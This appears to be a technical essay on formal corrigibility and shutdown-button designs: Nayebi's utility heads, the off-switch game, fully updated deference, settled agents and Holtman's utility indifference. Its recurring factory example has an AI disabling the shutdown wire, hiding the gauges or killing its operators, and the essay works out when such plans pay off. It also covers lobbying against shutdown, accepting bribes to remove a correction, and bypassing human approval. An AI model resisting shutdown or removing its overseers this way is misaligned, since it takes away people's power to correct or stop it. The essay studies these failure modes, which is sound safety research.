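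- $U_2$, switch access: 0 if the AI leaves the chance that the switch works as it would otherwise have been, and down to −1 if it changes that chance.
- $U_3$, truthfulness: +1 if every sentence the AI utters is true, −1 otherwise.
- $U_4$, caution: minus the average change in a set of auxiliary measures, each between 0 and 1.
- $U_5$, the task.

The total is $\alpha_1U_1+\dots+\alpha_5U_5$, with weights that fall from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$. The design caps the size of the task utility. Call that cap $M$, and let $c$ be the smallest penalty above zero that $U_4$ can impose. The weights must satisfy

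$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+M\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+M\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2M}{c}\,\alpha_5$$

The aim is that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on one of the safety heads. In the factory, $M$ is 100.1. If $c$ is 0.1, the weights 3,400, 2,300, 2,200, 2,100 and 1 meet all three conditions.

The sum is still a single number, so $U_2$ works like a penalty with $k$ = 2,300. The design adds a way to choose $k$. Because the task can never be worth more than $M$, the designers can set a large enough penalty without knowing what options the AI might find. The drawback is that the AI treats all outcomes above the cap as equally good.

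Large weights give only approximate priority. An action that lowers the chance of a working switch by one in 50,000 loses 0.046 points through $U_2$, so a tenth of a unit of output would outweigh it. Under a strict order of priority, the AI would instead consult each head only to break ties in the ones above it. A reader commenting on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, Nayebi's own summary of the work, pointed out that an AI with an uncertain model of the world will hardly ever find an exact tie, so in practice it would consult only the first head.

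Nayebi replied that the safety heads test a single step. The AI satisfies $U_1$ just by waiting, whatever it predicts about the future, so ties are common. The reader accepted this for the formal model but said the difficulty was building a real AI that considers only a single step for safety and still plans ahead for its task.

### A switch test with the answer filled in

To define a working switch, Nayebi uses a function $f$ that returns the next state of the world, given the present state $S$, the AI's move and the person's answer:

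$$\text{ButtonFunctional}(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(S,\text{wait},\text{OFF}) \text{ is a state in which the AI is off}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$U_2$ then compares the AI's move with doing nothing for one step:

$$U_2=-\left|\,P(\text{switch works after doing nothing})-P(\text{switch works after the move})\,\right|$$

Suppose the factory AI proposes one of its three plans and the operators approve it without seeing the harm. The table leaves out $U_4$ for now.

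| Approved plan | Deference | Switch access | Truthfulness | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leave everything intact | 3,400 | 0 | 2,200 | 100 | 5,700 |
| B: strip the wire | 3,400 | −2,300 | 2,200 | 100.1 | 3,400.1 |
| C: kill the operators | 3,400 | 0 | 2,200 | 100.1 | 5,700.1 |

Plan B fails clearly. With the wire gone, an answer of OFF no longer stops the AI, so ButtonFunctional falls from 1 to 0.

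Plan C leaves ButtonFunctional at 1 because the definition assumes that the answer is OFF and checks whether the AI stops. Nobody has to be alive to give the answer, just as nobody has to be alive to press the button under do(pressed) in the causal designs. The deference head doesn't help either, since it rewards the AI for waiting even if no answer can come.

As another safeguard, the design requires the operators to approve the plan first. They would refuse plan C if they understood it. But the truthfulness head penalises only false sentences, so an AI receives no penalty if it says nothing, or if it accurately describes the new vent without mentioning where it leads. Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can leave out crucial information, and relies on $U_4$ to address this.

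Whether $U_4$ covers plan C depends on the auxiliary measures. Nayebi suggests, for example, the highest probability that the AI ends up off within one step, taken over everything the environment might do. If that includes only the operators' actions, their deaths lower the measure from 1 to 0. If it also includes events such as a stranger walking in or a spanner falling on the button, plan C may not change the measure. The proofs don't require any particular measure.

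A reader of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* raised the same problem and asked for "don't kill all the humans" to be part of the core, since dead people can't correct anything. Nayebi answered that it fits into $U_4$ as another auxiliary measure. The reader thought $U_4$ was too low in the order. Nayebi said it could go into $U_2$ instead, but that $U_4$ was enough, because killing everyone removes many options for intervention and recovery at once.

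The proposed addition works for the factory. If $U_4$ has ten measures and one records whether the operators are alive, plan C loses 0.1 × 2,100 = 210 points, far more than the 0.1 it gains. But $U_4$ registers lost options only if some measure depends on living people, so the designers have to include one. They would need another for the gauges, since the operators can be alive and the switch working while nobody can see what the factory is doing. The designers are therefore back to listing what the AI should preserve, although each item now carries enough weight.

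### Replacing a battery

Because $U_2$ takes an absolute value, it penalises an increase in the chance that the button works as heavily as a decrease. Repairing a broken button raises ButtonFunctional from 0 to 1, so the AI loses 2,300 points. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible AI to repair a broken button or at least report it, but this AI gains no points for reporting it.

The penalty has changed between versions. In July 2025, Nayebi compared the switch after the AI's move with the switch as it was before. The version that came out in February 2026 compares it with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. The difference matters for a battery that is about to run flat:

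| What the AI does | $U_2$ in the first version | $U_2$ in the published version |
|---|---|---|
| replaces the battery before it runs flat | 0 | −1 |
| lets it run flat | −1 | 0 |
| replaces it after it has run flat | −1 | −1 |
| leaves it flat | 0 | 0 |

The first version thus contained a preservation incentive, at least until the switch failed. The published version removed that incentive and added a penalty for preventing the failure.

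The change is useful when, for example, the operators want to disconnect the button for an hour to service it. Under the first version, the AI loses points unless it stops them. The published version treats their work as part of what would have happened anyway, so the AI loses no points by letting them do it.

If $U_2$ only penalised decreases in the chance that the switch works, repairing it would earn no points, and the AI would still leave the battery flat to save 0.01 units. $U_2$ has to reward a working switch for the AI to repair it, but the AI would then also spend units on making a good switch slightly better. Raising the chance that it works from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent would earn about 0.2 points, so the AI would spend up to 0.2 units on it. Nayebi deliberately avoids this incentive so that the AI preserves existing access to shutdown instead of trying to maximise it. A reward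 that stopped rising once the chance reached 99.9 per cent would limit the spending and still give the AI a reason to replace the battery.

The AI can also lose points for helping with other corrections. The published version suggests an auxiliary measure that records whether the AI's heads and weights are unchanged, to stop it from altering them or persuading someone else to. The AI loses nothing if the operators install new weights themselves, but it loses points if they ask it to help and its help makes the change happen sooner.

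### What the theorems establish

According to Theorem 1, which covers a single round, the best policy always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, keeps $U_4$ at zero and otherwise does its task as well as it can. In the proof, Nayebi takes a policy that sometimes acts without approval and replaces those actions with waiting. This gains $2\alpha_1$ on deference and loses at most $2\alpha_3+\alpha_4+2M\alpha_5$ on the other heads, so the condition on $\alpha_1$ makes it an improvement. The proof uses the same kind of replacement for lies and for actions with side effects.

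The step about the switch assumes that "Waiting never disables the switch" and concludes that $U_2$ is always zero. But waiting means proposing an action, which the AI carries out if the person answers ON, and that action can disable the switch. In the factory, this happens when the operators approve plan B, which removes the wire. $U_2$ would stop the AI from proposing plan B when plan A is available, as intended, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

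Theorem 2 allows for mistakes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the amount by which the AI's planning falls short of the best policy, plus four times the largest error in its learned estimate of the total utility. The chance that it acts without approval, lies or has side effects is at most $C\varepsilon$, where $C$ shrinks as the gaps between the weights widen. With the factory's weights, $C$ is about 0.11. To keep the chance of failure below 1 per cent, even an AI that planned perfectly would have to estimate a total of several thousand points to within about 0.02. Wider gaps lower $C$, but they need larger weights, which magnify any error in a head. Damage to the switch isn't counted as a separate kind of failure, because the proof again assumes that it can't happen while the AI waits.

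Theorem 3 extends the result to many rounds. The AI adds up all five heads over time, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes each round count less than the one before. This gives the AI a new motive to avoid shutdown, because deference adds 3,400 points for every round in which it waits, and presumably nothing once it is off. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, escaping a one in ten chance of shutdown is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 3,400 = 306 points in the next round alone. That is more than the 210 points the AI loses by choosing plan C when $U_4$ counts the operators' lives.

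The theorem excludes such cases by requiring the gap that protects each head to be larger than anything later rounds could contribute. According to the appendix of the first version, this is possible for $\gamma$ up to 1/3 at best, and Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards if $\gamma$ is higher. The real limit is lower. The gap that protects $U_4$ is at most $\alpha_4$, while later rounds can contribute up to $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of the weights. Since the first three weights are all larger than $\alpha_4$, that sum exceeds $4\alpha_4$, which gives

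$$\frac{8\gamma}{1-\gamma}<1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma<\frac19$$

An AI with such a discount factor values the next round less than a ninth as much as the present one, and the round after that less than an eightieth as much, so it could hardly plan a long project.

The chance of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. The bound multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $1+\gamma^{-1}+\gamma^{-2}+\dots$, with one term per round. If $\gamma$ is 0.05, this factor reaches 168,421 after five rounds. Nayebi describes the chance of failure as rising linearly, which is true of its dependence on $\varepsilon$ but not on the number of rounds.

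The theorem assumes that any new agent the AI creates with a "spawn" command inherits the same five heads. This works if every new agent comes from that command. If the AI wrote software for running machinery as an ordinary program, that software would inherit none of the heads and would escape Hudson's penalty on new agents. Someone could also overwrite the heads. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible altered agent, whether it will ever misbehave, but that checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

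### A meter that the designers set

People can lose control gradually, without any one action that disables the switch. To represent this, Nayebi adds a "control meter" $L$, which runs from 0 for full human control to 1 for none. After an action $a_t$, it moves to

$$L_{t+1}=\min\{1,\;L_t+\eta(a_t)+\xi_t\}$$

where $\xi_t$ is random noise that averages zero and $\eta(a_t)$ is the risk that the designers have assigned to the action. A corrigible AI must not take an action that raises the expected reading above what it would be after doing nothing.

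The meter's reading depends on how risky the designers judged an action to be. If they assigned "adjust the ventilation" a risk of zero, the meter stays at zero while plan C kills the operators. Designers who knew which ventilation changes were deadly could forbid them without a meter.

The AI's utility doesn't include the reading either. The published version describes the meter as a mathematical device used only in the proof, which keeps the AI from gaming it. But none of the five heads makes the AI avoid actions with a high $\eta$. An approved, truthfully described action with no effect on the auxiliary measures could have $\eta$ = 0.5 and still count as a success. The proof assumes that the AI respects the meter and then works out how far the reading could drift.

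Even with that assumption, the bound is weak. The chance that the reading ever exceeds $x$ during $T$ rounds is at most $\exp(-x^2/2T)$. For a reading above 0.9, the bound is 67 per cent after one round and 96 per cent after ten. The true chance may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is.

### A guarantee of benefit that needs a perfect task

The last part of Theorem 3 concerns whether people are better off than if they had shut the AI down at the start. It assumes that they are vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense. Let $g$ be the lowest expected task utility in any round in which the AI hasn't failed. If there are no errors at all, the guaranteed benefit is

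$$(g-M)\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)$$

and errors can only reduce it. Nayebi notes that the guarantee has content when $g$ is at least $M$. But $M$ is the cap on the task utility, so $g$ can't be larger than $M$. The two can only be equal, which means that every round must achieve the highest value the task allows. The permitted error is then exactly zero. In the factory, a day of 100 units under a cap of 100.1 already makes the guaranteed benefit negative.

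The fault is in one step of the proof and looks repairable. The proof calculates the benefit by subtracting the value people would have got from an immediate shutdown. It sets that value to its maximum, $M$, and so compares the AI's worst round with the best possible shutdown. If shutting the factory down is worth 0, subtracting 0 instead gives a guaranteed benefit of $g(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)$ when there are no errors, which is positive whenever $g$ is. The condition $g\ge M$ was in the first version and is still in the published one.

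Nayebi first presented the design as "implementable" and suggested ways to measure each head in current language models, such as estimating the AI's causal influence on the switch for $U_2$. By November 2025, Nayebi had revised the abstract to claim a complete formal solution within the off-switch game instead. In the published paper, Nayebi adds that the results aren't a ready-made solution for current language models and leaves the question of how well an AI could learn the heads to later work.

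## Valuing the humans as a source of information

A penalty for damaging the shutdown chain must be large enough and cover the right kinds of damage. An AI might instead keep the operators alive, informed and within reach of the button because they know something it needs to know. This incentive would not require a list of forbidden acts, but it lasts only while the AI has something to learn from the operators.

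### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a game between a human and a robot, which Nayebi's design later built on. The robot is considering one action, worth $U_a$ to the human. She knows what it is worth to her, but she couldn't have written her preferences down for the robot in advance. The robot wants $U_a$ to be as high as possible and doesn't know what it is. It moves first and has three options:

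1. It can act at once, for instance by disabling its off-switch first. The result is worth $U_a$.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for $U_a$, or switches it off, for 0.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm, so the robot waits.

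Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ for the amount by which waiting beats the better of the other two options. If the human always decides correctly,

$$\Delta=\min\{\,E[U_a\mid U_a>0]\,P(U_a>0),\;\;E[-U_a\mid U_a<0]\,P(U_a<0)\,\}$$

The first term, the gain over switching off, is 6 here, and the second, the gain over acting, is 4, so Δ is 4. Their Theorem 1 shows that Δ is never negative and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

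This is an example of the general result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The robot learns from the human's choice whether $U_a$ is positive. If the switch instead tripped at random 40 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would disable the switch, just as it would protect itself from lightning, because a random shutdown carries no information about $U_a$.

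Thorstad points out that a request to stop is evidence of harm. An AI that plans ahead and is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to make sure such a request could reach it, even before anyone makes one.

### The factory with an uncertain AI

Suppose a day's production at the factory is worth either +10 or −10 to people, with the same probabilities as before. The operators can tell which from their gauges, and they press the button if it is −10. Each damaging plan adds 0.1. The operators' lives are given no value of their own in the table, to isolate the information motive. The last column shows the same plans once the AI is almost certain that production is good.

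| Plan | AI 60 per cent sure that production is good | AI 99.5 per cent sure |
|---|---|---|
| A: leave everything intact | 6 | 9.95 |
| B: strip the wire | 2.1 | 10 |
| C: kill the operators | 2.1 | 10 |
| D: brick up the doorway | 2.1 | 10 |
| E: remove the gauges | 2.1 | 10 |

While the AI is unsure, plan A is by far the best option. The causal designs protected either the wire but not the operators, or the operators but not their gauges. An AI that wants information has reason to protect all three, because it needs operators who are alive to answer and have gauges to base their answers on. It also has a reason not to deceive them, since it learns nothing from an answer it planted.

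The same motive would lead the AI to repair the button, and it would sacrifice up to 4 units to replace a flat battery. But a one in 100,000 chance of a hidden fault is an expected loss of only 0.00004 units, so it wouldn't use a tenth of the day's output on inspections, though an AI facing a penalty of a million units might.

### Fully updated deference

In the last column, acting without damaging anything is worth 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 10 = 9.9, and deferring is worth 0.995 × 10 = 9.95. The operators' judgement now adds only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 gained from damage, so the AI picks one of the destructive plans.

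If $p$ is the AI's probability that production is bad, and $p$ is below one half, deferring beats acting by $10p$. The AI therefore preserves the chain against an offer of 0.1 only while $p$ is above 1 per cent, and $p$ can fall below that quickly. Suppose the operators are three times as likely to react favourably on a day when production is good as on a day when it is bad, and the AI is trying to settle whether this kind of production is good. It starts with odds of 3 to 2 that it is. After four favourable reactions the odds are about 121 to 1, which puts $p$ below 1 per cent, and the AI strips the wire.

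People who want to shut down an AI may know something about its true goal that it doesn't, which gives an uncertain AI a reason to let them. But the AI can serve that goal even better by learning what they know, and once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. This is the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as an objection that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised against the agenda of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Its example is an AI that sets out to satisfy human preferences by tiling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Because the AI is unsure only about the colour, it has a reason to ask people which colour they like but no reason to ask whether they want paperclips.

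Defenders of the approach reply that an AI which has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correcting. It wouldn't kill the operators, because people don't want that, and losing the shutdown button's wire would do little harm. They think the real difficulty is whether the AI's way of learning leads to the right answer. The reply is sound, but people want a shutdown button in case the learning has gone wrong, and the AI has less reason to preserve humans as a source of information as it becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

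Another reply is that the operators will be useful again. At 99.5 per cent, the AI gains only 0.05 by stripping the wire. If another question as uncertain as the first came up later, being able to ask the operators would be worth 4. A one in eighty chance of such a question is therefore enough to make keeping the wire worthwhile. This makes the motive to keep it much more robust than the one-round game suggests, provided that new questions are uncertain. An AI that has learned people's general preferences can predict many of their answers, so those answers are worth less to it.

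### Operators who can be wrong

Now let the operators make mistakes. With probability $e$, they stop good production or allow bad production. Deferring is then worth $10(1-p)(1-e)-10pe$, acting is worth $10(1-2p)$, and the difference between them is

$$10\,(p-e)$$

The AI gains by deferring only if it is more likely to be wrong than the operators are. If its chance of being wrong is $p$ = 0.05 and theirs is $e$ = 0.1, acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5. The AI is then no longer just careless about the button but has a motive to escape it, and would give up as much as half a unit of value to cut the wire.

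Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch. They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about $U_a$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\dot\pi]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\dot\pi$ measures how sharply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first term offsets that loss and is large when the robot is very unsure and the human's choices follow $U_a$ closely.

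The formula also shows that operators can lose their protection by approving everything. Their choice then carries no information, so deferring is worth exactly as much as acting, and a gain of 0.1 decides between the two even at 60 per cent. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, notes that approaches based on deference need people who can judge whether to stop the AI and who will act on that judgement, and that "Neither is a given". People may be tempted to go on enjoying what the AI provides. If they give in, they also weaken the AI's reason to keep them.

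*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise assumes that the robot can't always trust the human to be rational. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an uncertain AI might not defer. First, it might not value learning, because the result about free information applies to agents that maximise expected utility and trust themselves to learn properly, and the AI may not be such an agent. Second, even if it does value learning, it may not be certain that it will learn people's actual preferences from what they do. In the factory, such doubts have the same effect as a higher $e$.

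Designers could try to keep the AI permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer programming a robot for unknown customers. When the designer made the robot more uncertain than its evidence warranted, it became more willing to wait, but beyond a certain point it created less value for the customers. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, as a capable AI would.

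### Learning the answer some other way

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game is limited because the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide what to do.

Suppose the factory's records show whether production is good and are right 99.5 per cent of the time. Relying on them instead of the operators is worth 0.6 × 0.995 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.005 × 10 = 5.95. Adding 0.1 for the copper makes 6.05, which is more than the 6 from leaving everything intact. The AI is as uncertain as it was at the start, but it strips the wire because it can check the records instead of asking the operators.

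The other source can even be the operators themselves. If the AI bricks up the doorway to the button but leaves an intercom, it can ask them whether production is harmful. It still stops when they say yes, so it gets the full 6 from their answer and 0.1 from the warmer building. But it stops only because it believes them, and if it no longer does, they have no button to press. The information motive protects people's ability to inform the AI, but it protects their power to stop the AI only if their pressing the button is the best way for the AI to find out what they think.

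### A mistake that the AI can't doubt

The argument also depends on the AI being uncertain about the right things. Carey's games mainly target this assumption, though they also test utility indifference. In them, a risky option is worth 2 or −50 to the human, depending on a number θ that only she knows, but a sign error makes a faulty AI value it at 2 or 54.

In one version, the human can order a shutdown before the AI completes the risky option, but no special code makes the AI obey. Shutting down is worth 0, so nothing the faulty AI could learn about θ from the order would make stopping look better. It continues, and the human loses on average whatever she does. She can gain on average if the programmers hard-code obedience and the AI cannot bypass the button.

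The AI in this example is uncertain about θ and knows the correct probabilities for it, but its uncertainty doesn't include the possibility that someone got the sign wrong. Carey adds that an incorrect prior, the probabilities the AI starts with, can cause the same failure. The theorems about deference require the AI to draw correct conclusions from what the human does. To guarantee that, designers would have to make the AI uncertain about everything that could matter. Carey considers this computationally intractable and so regards the theorems as "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

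In the factory, a sign error reverses the AI's incentive to preserve the operators. Suppose the error makes the AI value production at +10 in both cases. It expects the operators to press the button with probability 0.4 and sees no good reason for them to do so, so deferring is worth 6 to it and acting is worth 10. The faulty AI would therefore give up as much as 4 units to get rid of the operators, while a sound AI would give up as much as 4 to keep them.

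### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. A capable AI may have more sensors and think faster than the human, so *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player private information. The human is still rational, and both players still share the same payoff.

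In one example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it received is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The better policy therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though the assistant has exactly the same goal as the person.

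Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks before running code. If she sees the whole number, the best policy is for the assistant to run one of the two kinds of code without asking. Garber and colleagues explain that an assistant that asks about only one kind of code signals which kind it has by asking or not asking, and that the person's extra knowledge changes which signal is most useful.

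They also prove that there is a best policy in which the AI always defers if it knows nothing relevant beyond what the human knows, and one in which it never defers if the human knows nothing relevant beyond what the AI knows. An AI that can tell the human everything it has observed can also always defer. Partial communication is less dependable. In one of their constructions, allowing a single extra message takes the AI from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

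The gauges are especially at risk when people don't think about what the AI's question implies. Garber and colleagues show that giving such a person more information can lower the payoff, so an AI that chose what the person could see might prefer to show them less. Even an AI that shares the operators' goals could then have a reason to choose plan E.

All these results assume that asking is free. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) charges the AI for asking and the human for checking. In its off-switch case, the AI knows whether its proposal is low-risk or high-risk, and the human knows privately whether she is the kind of person who would object. Asking about everything is worse than asking only about high-risk proposals, because a question that always comes tells her nothing. If she would respond by switching the AI off, the loss is

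$$(1-q)\,[\,b\,(f+c_{\text{ov}})+c_{\text{ask}}\,]$$

where $q$ is the chance that the proposal is high-risk, $b$ is the chance that she is someone who objects, $f$ is the value of the good proposal that she stops, and the two $c$ terms are the costs of checking and asking. Costs like these shorten the life of the information motive. In the factory at 99.5 per cent, a charge of 0.06 for asking would make the AI bypass the operators even if copper were worthless.

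*The Oversight Game* (2025) bases deference on learned rewards rather than uncertainty. Its AI chooses between acting and asking in a wider range of settings than the off-switch game, which is the special case with a single decision, a human who always checks, and a check that either permits the action or shuts the AI down. The AI's motive to ask therefore needn't fade as it works out what people want. But the operators' safety depends on the rewards being right, and an AI that asks for the sake of a reward has no particular need for an informed answer.

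### Agents with nothing left to learn

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) examines agents that have lost the information motive because they expect no benefit from human correction, and calls them "settled". People's power to override a settled agent only lowers its expected utility, by the chance that they intervene times the loss if they do. In the original factory example, this is 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, which is what a plain maximiser gains by escaping shutdown.

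Clark's definition highlights a benefit that the off-switch game omits. An AI can be certain of its goal and still expect people to catch mistakes in how it pursues that goal. Suppose the factory AI is sure that production is good but knows that one day in fifty it makes a slip that turns +10 into −10, and that the operators would stop production on those days. Their presence raises its average from 9.6 to 9.8. The AI would therefore reject a plan that gained 0.1 by removing them, because it would lose 0.2, even though it has no uncertainty about preferences. Clark calls this protection a "wasting asset", because a more competent AI makes fewer slips for people to catch. An agent that plans ahead might also accept corrections early on and disable its overseers later.

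A settled AI with a good goal might still spare the overseers for the sake of their welfare. Clark argues that this is weak protection, because the people who can override an AI are a tiny part of the population it serves. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare equally, harming a few overseers subtracts very little. Clark's main concern is "capture", in which the AI makes intervention less likely by degrading the overseers' information, options or ability to coordinate. The goal itself deters capture only if

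$$\rho\ge N$$

where $\rho$ is the overseers' share of the population and $N$ is the share of the goal that the AI would gain by capturing them. Clark assumes about 20,000 overseers worldwide among 8.1 billion people, which makes $\rho$ about 2.5 in a million. To deter capture that gains a thousandth of the goal, overseers would have to be 400 times as numerous.

The same arithmetic applies to plan C. Suppose the factory serves a million people, ten of them operators, and everyone's total welfare is 100 units. Killing all ten operators subtracts 0.001 units and the shorter vent adds 0.1, so an AI that correctly counts the operators' lives as part of total welfare still kills them.

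The result depends on several conditions. The most the AI could achieve must be about as large as the population's total welfare. Capture must harm only the overseers, which is false if being governed by an unaccountable AI itself harms everyone. And the overseers' autonomy must be one quantity among others in the AI's goal, not a limit that no gain can justify crossing. If we don't assume that the AI is settled, the condition becomes roughly $N\le\rho+F$, where $F$ is the value of the corrections the AI would lose by capturing its overseers. Unlike $\rho$, $F$ doesn't shrink as the population grows, so a few well-informed operators can be worth keeping for the sake of billions of people.

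Clark conjectures that AI systems will be settled by default, because current training methods don't give a model probabilities over what its own goal is. Clark concedes that this covers only half of the definition. When people train a model by correcting its errors, they may also teach it to expect useful correction. A rival view, which Clark attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that rewarding deference in training could make it stable. Clark doesn't think the current evidence is enough to decide between the two views.

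## Making continued operation depend on the humans

An AI that has nothing left to learn from its operators may still need them, either because it can't keep working without their permission or because it wants something that only a working shutdown button can give it.

### A correction calculated at the moment of the press

Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* simulates an AI that runs a car factory. Each petrol car earns it 2 until people press a button telling it to stop making them, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. At each time step, the AI can make ten cars, or make nine and use the spare capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later. Without a correction, the AI lobbied for a later press whenever its lobbying had any effect.

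Holtman removes the lobbying with a version of utility indifference. When people press the button, the AI starts pursuing its shutdown goal and receives a single payment:

$$f_c(x)=V_N(x)-V_S(x)$$

$x$ is the state of the world when the button is pressed. $V_N(x)$ is the total reward an AI pursuing the task could still collect from there, and $V_S(x)$ is the total an AI pursuing the shutdown goal could collect. After a press, the AI therefore expects $V_N(x)$ altogether, the same as if it could carry on with the task. The corrected AI didn't lobby at any strength of influence that Holtman tried.

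Under the correction that Soares and colleagues use, a mechanical arm that presses the button after a lost bet improves the odds. Holtman's correction removes this advantage because it starts from the actual state when the button is pressed. In the simulation, Holtman's AI took the bet only if its chance of winning was at least one half.

Until someone presses the button, however, this AI still acts as if it will be able to pursue its task forever. In another simulation, it could press or disable the button, which could affect production for that step. It left the button alone if interfering cut production by 1 per cent, had no preference if production stayed the same, and interfered if doing so raised production by 1 per cent. Plans B and C, which strip the wire and kill the operators, raise output by 0.1 per cent, so it would choose one of them.

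Holtman concludes that designers must ensure that interfering with the button uses up resources, and considers this "typically not very difficult". That is plausible for interfering with the wire, but harder to arrange for interfering with the operators.

### What the emergent incentive protects

Holtman claims that the AI also has an "emergent incentive" to preserve its shutdown goal. Suppose a proper stop is worth 50 and the task is worth 100. After a press, an intact AI gets 50 + (100 − 50) = 100. If the AI has rewritten itself to keep running after a press, that behaviour is worth 0 under its present goals. The correction still subtracts the 50 that an intact AI could have got by stopping, so the total is 0 + (100 − 50) = 50. With a one in ten chance of a press, the AI loses an average of 5 units by rewriting itself.

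The incentive protects the AI's goal but not the equipment outside the AI. If the AI wrecks the equipment needed for a proper stop, even an intact AI could earn only 0 by stopping, so the correction subtracts 0 and the total returns to 100. In the simulation, the AI wouldn't give up a single petrol car to save the machinery it would need to make electric cars after a button press.

The AI can be bribed to change even its goal. When a visitor to the simulated factory offered extra cars in return for deleting the correction, the AI refused four and accepted six. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function raised the bribe needed to just over 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that a very large penalty would make the AI devote many resources to protection against giant meteorites, and would let anyone extort cars from it with a barely credible threat.

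To protect the equipment, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 in every step in which $V_S(x)$ is below a threshold, and the AI then gives up the one car. But $V_S(x)$ measures what the AI could achieve if it already had the shutdown goal. In the factory example, an AI with that goal would stop production even if the wire were gone and the operators were dead. The penalty therefore protects the machinery's brakes but not the wire or the operators, and plans B and C still score 100.1 against 100 for plan A.

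### The dispute about successors

Wentworth, who co-designed the two-subagent AI, thought after a short reading that Holtman's design didn't work. Before the button is pressed, Holtman's AI expects to pursue its task indefinitely, so Wentworth saw no reason for it to build successors that people can shut down. One of Holtman's defenders pointed to a simulation in which the AI could add a second petrol-car line, either one that stopped when the AI sent it a signal or one that never stopped. With the correction alone, the AI had no preference, but adding the penalty made it build the line that could stop.

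Wentworth then proposed a pen-and-paper test. The AI's only choice is which of two machines to build. One makes a petrol car at every step forever. The other makes petrol cars until people press the button, then switches to electric ones. Wentworth predicted that an AI with only the correction would prefer the machine that ignores the button, and was less sure about an AI with the penalty.

In Holtman's simulations, each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The petrol machine's task value from the button press onwards is therefore 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, and the switching machine's is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The correction gives the AI the task value, so it prefers the petrol machine, as Wentworth predicted. The simulation showed no preference because its second line responded to a signal from the AI instead of to the button. $V_N$ is calculated for an AI that is still pursuing the task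 and so never sends the stop signal, which makes the two lines equally productive.

The penalty reverses the result. Under the shutdown goal, the petrol machine is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, which is below Holtman's threshold of 5, so the AI loses 10,000 at every step. The switching machine is worth 10 after the press and incurs no further penalty. Wentworth is therefore right about the correction on its own, but the defender is right about the full design, at least in this case.

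Even under the full design, the AI prefers machines that get their stop signal from it over machines wired to the button, because $V_N$ is 20 for the first kind and 10 for the second. If the wire to the AI then fails, all of its machines keep running too. The penalty also depends on what the shutdown goal counts. In Holtman's example, the goal counts finished cars, so it gives the AI no reason to make a sub-agent that builds only petrol engines stoppable. Holtman expects that an AI unsure of its future sub-goals will want helpers it can stop and redirect, and also suggests making components with stop functions the cheapest ones to buy.

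### Permission that has to keep arriving

Holtman gives an example of a shutdown button that is hard to disable. A centre run by people regularly sends the AI a new message, signed with a secret key, that permits it to continue its task. A program inside the AI checks for these messages and, if they stop, acts as if the button had been pressed. To disable the button, the AI would have to break the encryption or steal the key, and Holtman would guard the centre well enough that stealing it would take a lot of resources.

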